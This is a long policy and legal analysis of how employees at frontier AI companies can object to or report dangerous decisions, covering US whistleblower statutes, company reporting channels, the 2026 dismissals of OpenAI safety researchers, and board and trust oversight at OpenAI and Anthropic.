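The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argued that the framework was voluntary "in name only". An employee who agreed would struggle to argue this publicly without the framework's text.

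What an employee may disclose depends on whether officials have classified the information or only kept it private. If it is only private, the main constraints are the employee's confidentiality agreement and trade secret law. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from enforcing a contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report. It also bars contracts that prevent reports protected by section 1102.5.

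Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code also gives a person immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers including a trade secret in a court filing made under seal. It does not cover giving a trade secret to a journalist, breaking into files to obtain one, or reporting a danger that the employee believes is legal.

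Disclosing classified information carries far greater legal risk. Sharing it with someone not authorised to receive it can bring up to ten years in prison for each offence, and none of the whistleblower laws described here permits this. The EU Directive leaves national rules on classified information in place.

Under the executive order that governs classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or had someone produce for it, and they may not classify it to hide a violation of law. A company's tests of its own model are not classified just because the results are frightening. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which courts very rarely allow. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that the framework's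 benchmarking process will be classified, so an employee who sees a model's score on a government test may have classified information about their own company's product.

Section 4701 of Title 10 lets employees of defence contractors report a violation of law related to a Defense Department contract, gross mismanagement of such a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The people they can report to include members of Congress, inspectors general, the officials who oversee the contract and company staff who investigate misconduct. Inspectors general are watchdogs inside government departments who have some independence from the departments' leaders. Gitau and colleagues point to a similar law for contractors of other federal agencies, section 4712 of Title 41.

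Under Section 4701, a company cannot excuse retaliation by showing that a Pentagon official asked for it, unless the official had the authority to issue a directive and the directive left the company no choice. The employee has three years to complain to the Defense Department's inspector general, and can sue if the department rejects the complaint or does not decide within 210 days.

The law does not cover employees of an intelligence agency's contractor if their disclosure concerns the agency's activities or if they learned the information while working for the agency. The NSA is an intelligence agency, and its director decides which models count as covered frontier models under the June executive order. Employees who help the NSA test a model under a contract may therefore lack the protection that colleagues on an ordinary Pentagon project have.

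The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives employees of intelligence contractors a narrow route for disclosure. An employee can take an "urgent concern" to the relevant inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee can approach the committees directly, but must tell the agency first and follow its instructions on security. A separate statute forbids retaliation but leaves enforcement to the president, so the employee cannot simply sue.

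An urgent concern includes a serious abuse or a violation of law. The definition excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters", such as an employee's belief that the government should not use AI for some lawful intelligence purpose.

### A dangerous but lawful request

Suppose the White House privately asks an AI company to release a new model six weeks early so that electricity companies can use it to find flaws in their systems. The company can refuse without legal penalty. A safety researcher in San Francisco thinks attackers will benefit more from the model than defenders, and that the company needs the six weeks to finish its safeguards. She accepts that the request is legal.

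If she refuses to help prepare the release, the company can probably fire her. Section 1102.5(c) protects refusals to do illegal tasks, and this one is legal. The National Labor Relations Act doesn't protect a lone objection to a product. The First Amendment doesn't apply to the company unless she can show officials coerced it into punishing her. If she worked in New York, section 740 would protect her refusal, provided she reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific.

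Reporting gives her more options. Her job is to assess these risks, so she is a covered employee under SB 53. If her tests show the model carrying out attacks on power networks without supervision, and one such attack could plausibly cause more than $1 billion in damage, she can take the results to her manager or the attorney general. But if she argues that nobody will know how dangerous the model is until testing ends, she may have trouble calling the danger "specific". This uncertainty is often the best reason to delay a release, but the statute may not protect her for reporting it.

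The company might reply that the request was lawful activity of the federal government, which SB 53 excludes. That argument seems weak here because the risk comes from criminals misusing a product that the company chose to release, not from anything the government does with it. The argument would be stronger if the government were the model's only user. The statute's wording allows both readings.

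She would do better to check whether the company has broken its own framework. If the framework requires the unfinished tests before a release of this kind, skipping them would violate SB 53, and a mere request from the White House does not excuse the violation. She could report it without proving that anyone was in danger, and so could a colleague who did not work on safety. Section 1833(b) would then protect her from a trade-secret claim over what she told the attorney general in confidence. That protection might not apply if she reported only a danger that broke no law, although suing her over the report could itself count as retaliation under SB 53.

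An employee can use section 1102.5 to report a broken promise only if the law requires the company to keep it. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and independent auditors, Lau and colleagues reported. The accord is voluntary, so breaching it is not in itself a violation she can report under that section. If her company had copied the commitment into its published framework, the breach would be a violation she could report.

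If the release were part of a Pentagon contract, she could take her evidence to an inspector general or a member of Congress and try to claim protection under section 4701. If the federal bill became law, it would protect her for reporting the danger, but the company could answer that it had responded appropriately by adding monitoring. A colleague in London could report the danger without identifying any breach. None of the American statutes discussed here would protect her from dismissal for telling a reporter that the company was making a reckless but lawful decision.

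An employee would also have less protection if she objected to withdrawing a model. In June, an Anthropic employee might have believed that withdrawing Mythos would leave hospitals open to attack. SB 53 gives safety researchers a specific right to warn the attorney general about harm that a model helps to cause, but not about harm that it could have prevented, so her warning would fall outside the danger provision however many people were at risk. She could have reported a reasonable belief that the order itself was unlawful. California courts have applied section 1102.5 to reports about wrongdoing by people other than the employer, but it is uncertain whether they would extend it to a complaint about the Commerce Department.

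## How do companies' own channels for dissent work, and can staff trust them?

Where the law doesn't protect dissent, companies can do so by promising not to punish staff who object to lawful decisions. Several AI companies have made such promises since 2024. Before that, OpenAI asked departing employees to agree not to criticise it.

### From silence agreements to hotlines

Daniel Kokotajlo said that when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, the company gave him exit paperwork containing a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to speak badly of it. VentureBeat reported that he gave up his vested equity, the stake in the company he had already earned, so that he could criticise it freely. Documents leaked to the news site Vox that May showed that OpenAI had put similar pressure on other former employees. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the agreements.

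On June 4, Kokotajlo and 12 others published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the signers worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still did signed anonymously. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their models but have little obligation to share it, which leaves employees among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked companies to accept four principles:

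1. Companies will not use agreements to ban criticism about risks, or punish critics through money they have already earned.
2. Current and former staff will have a verifiably anonymous way to raise risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Staff may also discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

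The fourth principle is the most demanding for companies. The signers accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should try the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted staff to stay free to go public. But they seem to leave it to the employee to judge whether a process is adequate and whether it has failed. Managers may stop telling safety researchers their plans if they expect a researcher who loses an argument to publish them.

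OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It had opened the hotline in April, before the letter. Reports to the hotline go to the company's own staff, but the signers also wanted a way to reach regulators and an independent organisation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reported another complaint that the company had barred employees from talking to regulators. The Office of Senator Schatz wrote to OpenAI to ask what reporting channels it had and whom those channels reported to.

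In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier company to publish its whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that advises staff at AI companies and campaigns for companies to publish these policies. Anthropic later published a narrower policy, and in January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one. In *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, Drew linked the changes to concerns that AI start-ups ignore standard rules.

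### What OpenAI lets its staff report

Under its current policy, OpenAI (2026) lets anyone who works for it, including interns and contractors, report two kinds of problem. "Misconduct" covers breaches of law or company policy and dangers to health and safety at work. An "AI safety concern" is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm its customers, other people or society. Staff don't have to identify a broken rule to raise a safety concern, so a researcher who thinks a lawful release is reckless can report it.

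An OpenAI employee who reports a safety concern about a release should not expect the process to overturn it. The Compliance team asks whether "the right decision makers" are deciding on the basis of enough information. It consults experts and can pass the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. It can also conclude that the right people are already dealing with it. Reports of misconduct, by contrast, go to an investigator who gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a rule. OpenAI states that the process for safety concerns is not a formal investigation and that some employees will remain dissatisfied.

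OpenAI also advises employees who lose an argument to consider whether the decision was well meant, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If it was, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This is reasonable for most disagreements, since no company could reconsider every launch that someone opposed. But a dissenter can accept that the decision met all three tests and still believe that the model will cause deaths.

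OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally promises an update within 30 days, but it sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. A safety review could easily last longer than the argument about the release. Neither process allows an appeal.

Staff can report anonymously through the hotline, now called the Integrity Line, and exchange messages with Compliance without giving their names. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify them. But software cannot hide identifying details in the report itself, such as a test result that only four people have seen.

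OpenAI bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, helps someone else do so or refuses to take part in misconduct. Its definition of retaliation includes subtle punishments, such as a pattern of isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". This wording does not protect an employee who refuses a lawful task. If an employee gets a bad review after making a complaint, they may have to argue about whether the feedback was honest.

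### What the other companies have disclosed

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI points out that it is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, and that Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators, can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. According to *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, the company introduced the channel as a way to reach its Responsible Scaling Officer. This is awkward if the complaint concerns a decision the officer helped make.

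A channel for reporting violations of a company's safety policy becomes less useful as the policy loosens. Anthropic has dropped its 2023 pause commitment, so an employee who wants a pause now has less to report as a violation. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels: one for violations of its scaling policy, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services. The employee could use the forum instead, but Anthropic describes only the first channel as anonymous.

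Google publishes a general code of conduct but keeps its more specific whistleblowing policies internal. xAI also keeps its policy private. In July 2025, it explained to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that the policy "only applies to xAI employees", though job applicants might also want to read it. Meta had not published its policy by January 2026, according to AIWI.

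Most of what outsiders know about the unpublished policies comes from a survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) ran for its AI Safety Index, a comparison of AI companies. Companies described their policies by choosing from fixed lists of options. The survey has no answers from Meta. The table shows some of the answers from November 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
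| **Covers safety concerns that may break no policy** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Covers pressure to compromise safety standards** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Covers misleading outsiders about a model** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Anonymous reporting** | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, but no safeguards specified |
| **Deadlines** | None (OpenAI has since added some for misconduct) | No answer | Acknowledgement in 7 days, outcome in 90 | None |
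| **Specific penalties for people who retaliate** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

On these answers, Google DeepMind has the strongest policy. It was the only company to say that staff can take a concern to the board or to regulators if it misses its own deadlines. xAI has the weakest policy, which covers only violations of the law, so an employee who objected to a lawful release would have no formal channel. But these are the companies' own descriptions of documents that outsiders mostly cannot read, and they don't show whether the companies follow their policies.

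The survey also shows that companies have made progress since the 2024 letter. OpenAI said it now uses non-disparagement clauses only where both sides agree not to criticise each other. Anthropic said its agreements contain nothing that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. Google DeepMind said its clauses restrict only public disclosure.

Progress on the letter's fourth principle is harder to judge. The institute asked whether companies protect staff who go to regulators, accredited journalists, civil society groups or other outsiders when internal channels fail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose "full" protection, but OpenAI added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce laws. That is a much narrower commitment, and the omission of civil society groups became important a year later.

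### Reporting a government direction

Neither OpenAI's policy nor the survey's list of topics mentions government directions. An employee who objects to one would have to present the objection as another kind of concern, and how easy that is depends on what the government wants.

If officials wanted a company to drop a limit, as the Pentagon did in February, an OpenAI employee could report the harm the model might do without it. Three companies say they cover pressure to compromise safety standards. Employees there could also report the demand itself, if their company accepts that such pressure can come from outside.

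Objecting to a withdrawal is harder. When Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department and withdrew Mythos in June, it did not obviously violate its scaling policy. An employee who opposed a similar withdrawal at OpenAI would be worried about losing a model, but OpenAI defines a safety concern as harm that its technology could cause. The channels therefore work better for employees who are more cautious than the government than for those who are less cautious. A company could answer either kind of objection by saying that the right people had considered the direction and decided to comply.

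### What outside reviewers found

AIWI gave OpenAI's policy the most thorough outside review. It first assessed the 2024 version against the EU Whistleblower Directive, best-practice principles from the anti-corruption group Transparency International, and OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute. Specialists in whistleblowing law and governance contributed. AIWI then checked the 2026 version against its own 13 recommendations and found that OpenAI had at least partly met eight, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI had sent OpenAI its findings, but the company said it was already revising the policy.

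AIWI praised the separate category for safety concerns. It also praised the larger role for Compliance, because company lawyers have a duty to protect the company, but it could not tell how independent Compliance is from the legal department, human resources or executives. OpenAI does not describe a separate process for complaints about senior leaders, or promise to publish figures on how the system performs. Its promise to get consent from the person who made a report before sharing their identity appears only in an appendix for the European Union.

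The most serious doubt is whether employees could enforce the promise not to retaliate. AIWI notes that American technology companies usually reserve the right in employment contracts to dismiss staff at will, and that an internal policy does not normally override this. An employee who faced retaliation would probably have to rely on statutes such as SB 53. AIWI therefore advises people with serious concerns to see an independent lawyer before reporting internally.

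It also cites research finding that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This shows that using the approved channel does not guarantee safety. It does not show that reporting internally is more dangerous than going to a regulator, because most people may report internally first. Elsewhere, AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' policies.

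How far staff should trust a channel depends on what they want from it. OpenAI's channel is a sensible way to tell leadership about a problem it may have missed, or to create a record that someone raised the problem. Employees have much less reason to rely on the channel when leadership knows about the problem and has decided to go ahead.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had worked on the investigation into July's Hugging Face breach. According to the Office of Representative Casar, the breach appears to have happened several days before OpenAI noticed it. OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, and gave them six days to examine its internal records. METR published a detailed report in late August.

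The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their accounts on X and in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each gave a different reason for the dismissal.

Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI. He said the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing and did not say what he had done wrong or when. He believes he followed OpenAI's policies as they stood, but says the company was still developing them during the investigation.

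**Balesni** studied whether models behave as intended. He was also working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, so that people can still follow a model's reasoning and check what it is doing. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and that it implied he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any. The letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, checked with his managers, and discussed the work with board members and top executives.

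Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. She said the company dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her access to the email to help with recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove that access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

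OpenAI disputes that it punished anyone for speaking out. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

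The researchers sent their letter to three bodies with oversight of safety at OpenAI and published it on October 8. They wrote that the dismissals were frightening their former colleagues. They recommended that OpenAI keep its September promise to give outside evaluators continuing access, avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and protect open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups, including through clear rules on how employees may work with those groups. The research leader wrote in the memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations.

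By October 9, OpenAI had not published its evidence or said which policies the three researchers had broken, what information they had mishandled or who had received it. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Rumours also circulated about a leak to The Information concerning new model designs that might be harder to monitor. The researchers denied being the source and said the article had damaged their own work. They had also heard allegations about a memo written for the board, but said OpenAI had never raised these with them. METR declined to comment.

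Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". Charlie Bullock of LawAI withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss the three employees. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably should not be one.

The two accounts conflict over why OpenAI acted, but they differ less over what happened than the argument on social media suggested. Balesni could have removed everything he considered sensitive and still have sent something that OpenAI considered secret. Wang agrees that she opened an email she was not meant to read. Neither side has produced evidence of how OpenAI handled similar cases, so it is unclear whether the company would have fired people less involved with outside safety groups for the same conduct.

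### When talking to outsiders is the job

OpenAI's policy lets staff report a concern to a government body without asking permission, but it lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct. METR is a private nonprofit, so staff who share information with it breach the policy unless OpenAI has authorised the disclosure.

Korbak's role plainly allowed him to tell METR some things, but nobody can list them all in advance. If an evaluator asks why OpenAI took days to notice an intrusion, a useful answer would explain how the company monitors its models, which might reveal how it has built its infrastructure. The employee can answer and risk a breach, decline and weaken the investigation, or ask for permission while the six days run out.

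Asking a manager may not be enough either. By Balesni's account, he asked and still lost his job. If OpenAI's account is right, any approval he had did not cover what he shared. Colleagues who know only what the two sides have published cannot tell which account is right, so they cannot learn from his case what they can safely share. The letter makes the same complaint: "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

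A company under investigation also has an interest in concluding that an employee told the investigators too much. It may reach that conclusion honestly, but staff cannot check this if the company keeps its reasons private.

OpenAI has good reasons to restrict what its staff disclose. A description of its infrastructure could help someone break into it, and details of how it trains models would be valuable to rivals and foreign governments. When it announced the policy, OpenAI cited national security as the reason its confidentiality agreements still forbid revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. A leak can do harm even when the motive is good. If a concern for safety excused any disclosure, the company could hardly discipline anyone who claimed to have one, and it would probably give fewer outsiders access. OpenAI may also have withheld details of the dismissals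 partly out of fairness to the three people it dismissed, though all three have complained about the lack of detail.

OpenAI claims that its policies were clear and also agrees that staff need clearer guidance. Both can be true, because rules on storing and sending sensitive files can be precise while those on answering an evaluator's questions remain vague. For each investigation, the company could write down what staff may share, name someone who can approve exceptions within hours, and record the approvals. Employees would then know most of what they need to before they speak, and OpenAI could prove much more easily that someone had ignored the rules.

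## What can boards and outside overseers do?

When an AI company's leaders knowingly accept a danger, only the board and whoever chooses the board can still overrule them from inside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given part of that power to people who do not run the business. On paper, these people can halt a release at OpenAI and replace most of the directors at Anthropic. There is very little public evidence that anyone has used such powers against management. The one clear attempt, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, failed within days.

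### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee began in 2024 by making recommendations to the board. That September it became an independent oversight committee, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Executives brief it on safety tests before each major release. OpenAI said that the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a launch until the company had dealt with its concerns. This wording left it unclear whether the committee could delay a launch alone.

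A 2025 agreement with California's attorney general made explicit the committee's power to halt a release. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the committee can now do so even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. The Foundation owns only 26% of the company but can appoint and remove all of its directors.

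Altman or someone he designates still decides whether to release a model. The committee can veto a release, but nothing suggests that it can order one. An employee who thinks the company is holding a model back for no good reason would gain nothing by approaching the committee.

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The other members OpenAI named in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; the retired general Paul Nakasone; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI models on human feedback, joined in September 2026.

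Christiano is unlikely to be complacent about AI risk as a member of OpenAI's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

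The committee does badly on that standard because so little of what it does is visible. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It is unclear what part the committee played, if any. Management may have agreed with the researchers, or it may have expected the committee to insist on a delay. A veto can influence decisions without being used, but outsiders can't tell whether a veto is working this way or nobody would dare to use it.

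Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents by September 11, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Two days earlier, Senator Richard Blumenthal had asked OpenAI when the committee learned of the breaches and what it had done about the investigation. He also asked for any recommendations that the board or the company had rejected, and set a deadline of September 24 (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). Even a full reply, if kept private, would not help an employee decide whether the committee is worth approaching.

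Employees have no clear way to reach the committee on their own. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would hear regularly from "representatives" of the safety and security teams, but did not say who would choose them. Other employees can report a concern to Compliance, which may pass it to a board committee. The three researchers dismissed in October wrote to the bodies that oversee safety only after they had lost their jobs.

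California's SB 53 gives safety staff a partial way around management, because their anonymous reports must reach the company's directors at least once a quarter. But Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, so the law may not guarantee that a report reaches him. Quarterly reporting may also be too slow, since most disputes about a release last less than a quarter.

### What the attorneys general secured

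OpenAI began as a charity, so it could not restructure without satisfying the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's first plan, said it would have left the nonprofit to run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education, with no explicit role in AI safety. Former employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general to block the plan. They argued that the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to humanity, while the new company's directors would owe part of theirs to shareholders, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

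In October 2025, California and Delaware let OpenAI's revised recapitalization plan go ahead. Its terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in a statement of no objection, which the Delaware Department of Justice announced in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A later review by Not For Private Gain (2026) counted 20 concessions.

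The coalition considers one of them the most important: when directors make safety and security decisions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, not profit. The rule's effect therefore depends largely on what counts as a safety decision. A sales team may see a launch date as a business matter, while a researcher whose tests are unfinished sees it as a safety matter. The directors will often decide which it is.

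Other conditions protect the overseers. The Foundation keeps its right to choose the company's directors, and Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant governance changes. The Foundation had a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Kolter and Christiano appear to fill those places, though Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

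Critics doubt that this amounts to control. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thought the settlement offered stronger protection than the earlier proposals. But she told Stokel-Walker that many Foundation directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

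The attorneys general have a better record than the committee, at least in public. They got OpenAI to change its structure, and they can go to court if it breaks its promises. Employees can also contact them without asking anyone at the company, but the law may not protect employees who do. SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general about catastrophic dangers and breaches of the statute, but a broken condition of the restructuring may be neither. SB 53 does not name Delaware's attorney general as a recipient of protected reports.

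Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had the same leverage over how it set itself up.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to oversee the company. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and it holds a special share that lets it elect and remove directors. At first it could choose one of five directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It can now choose four of seven.

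Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs Anthropic's trustees. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the others as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty in October. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The trustees could partly make up for that by using their right to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

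The Trust influences a release mainly through the directors it elects. The trustees advise the board and management on critical decisions, as Anthropic said when Bernanke joined, and receive advance notice of certain major actions. If they object, they can press their directors or replace them. That could change the company's direction over months, but it is poorly suited to stopping a launch that is days away. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, which is a more direct power than those Anthropic has described publicly.

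Nor is it clear that the board has to approve a launch. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to it. The board does have a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

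The Trust has not always used its power. Its appointees became a majority of the board when Narasimhan joined, but one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026. His seat was still empty on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by a writer using the name loops (2026). So when the Commerce Department's order arrived in June, the board had three Trust appointees and three other directors. Under the company's rules as they stood in October, the chief executive breaks a tie. The Trust, which is meant to be independent of management, therefore went at least four months without the majority it was entitled to because it had not filled a vacancy.

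Since Anthropic went public in November, its co-founders have held 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. Anthropic has issued its other employees a separate class of shares that carries votes on "certain limited matters" (Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026)). By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

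That gives Anthropic's staff a formal power that few employees anywhere have. But they would share it with the company's leaders, and it is a power to override the Trust. It does not help a minority of researchers who want the Trust to restrain management.

Those researchers appear to have no formal way to take a concern to the trustees. The Trust's founding agreement was unpublished in early October, so staff could not check whether it gives trustees any right to hear from employees. An employee can still write to a trustee, but has no assurance of confidentiality or a reply. The quarterly reports that directors receive under SB 53 would at least reach those the Trust appointed.

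### What directors may do about a government direction

None of these bodies can authorise a company to break the law. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware lets corporations pursue only lawful business by lawful means. The state's Court of Chancery applied this rule in *In re Massey Energy* (2011), a shareholder case that followed a coal mine explosion that killed 29 people. It held that directors cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law. A Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for a knowing violation of the law.

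Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Directors may therefore pursue broader aims than profit, but they must still use lawful means.

The law gives directors a lot of freedom. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law protects a balancing decision if the directors are informed, have no conflict of interest and do not choose something that no person of sound judgement would approve. A board would probably be safe in court whether it gave up a billion dollars by delaying a dangerous model or released the model against a researcher's warning after thinking carefully about the risk.

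Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so a few long-serving Anthropic employees could probably qualify together. They would then have to overcome section 365, and by 2025 legal scholars had found no case in which anyone had won.

If a company receives a binding order like the one Anthropic received in June, its board can ask a court to suspend the order, or comply and object publicly. It can also close the product to everyone, as Anthropic did. But it cannot tell engineers to leave foreign customers connected, even if every director thinks the order is foolish.

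The decision is harder when directors believe an order is invalid. A board that relied on a careful legal opinion that using Fable remotely was not an export might not have been "knowingly" breaking the law. But if that opinion was wrong, the board would have put the company at risk, and the employees who carried out its instructions at risk of prison. It could have tested the same argument without that risk by suing first.

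Discontinuing the product works less well against an order to supply it, such as the one Hegseth threatened to issue under the Defense Production Act. A board could argue that the company no longer sells the model, but if the company stopped selling it the day after the order arrived, a court might well see that as a refusal.

A board can decide freely how to respond to a government request that is not a binding order. When officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, its directors could lawfully have agreed, refused, or agreed for two weeks. If officials had instead wanted the model released early, the Safety and Security Committee could still have held it back. The committee's veto is most useful to an employee when the government is less cautious than the company's researchers and has not issued an order. An employee who objects to a binding order can still ask the board to take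 other steps, such as suing or making a public statement.

### November 2023

OpenAI's board used its strongest power on November 17, 2023, when it fired Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. At the time, the nonprofit's directors controlled the company and investors could not vote them out. But nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman, signed the staff's letter making that threat. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him lost their seats.

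The directors gave way, though no court had overturned their decision, because an AI company consists largely of people who know how to train models. Those people had somewhere else to work, and legal control of OpenAI would have been worth little without them.

Few of the employees who signed were choosing between a cautious release and a reckless one, so it would be too simple to say that they voted against safety. An independent review later found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, although Fortune repeats reports that safety played some part. Many employees also had a financial reason to sign, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that depended on the company surviving, and some may have thought that OpenAI would collapse if Altman stayed away.

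Still, their pressure removed the directors who had been most willing to confront the chief executive, which is the strongest available evidence that staff power does not always favour caution. In September 2026 it did favour caution, when researchers' concerns led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Whether employees push for caution depends on what they believe and what they stand to lose.

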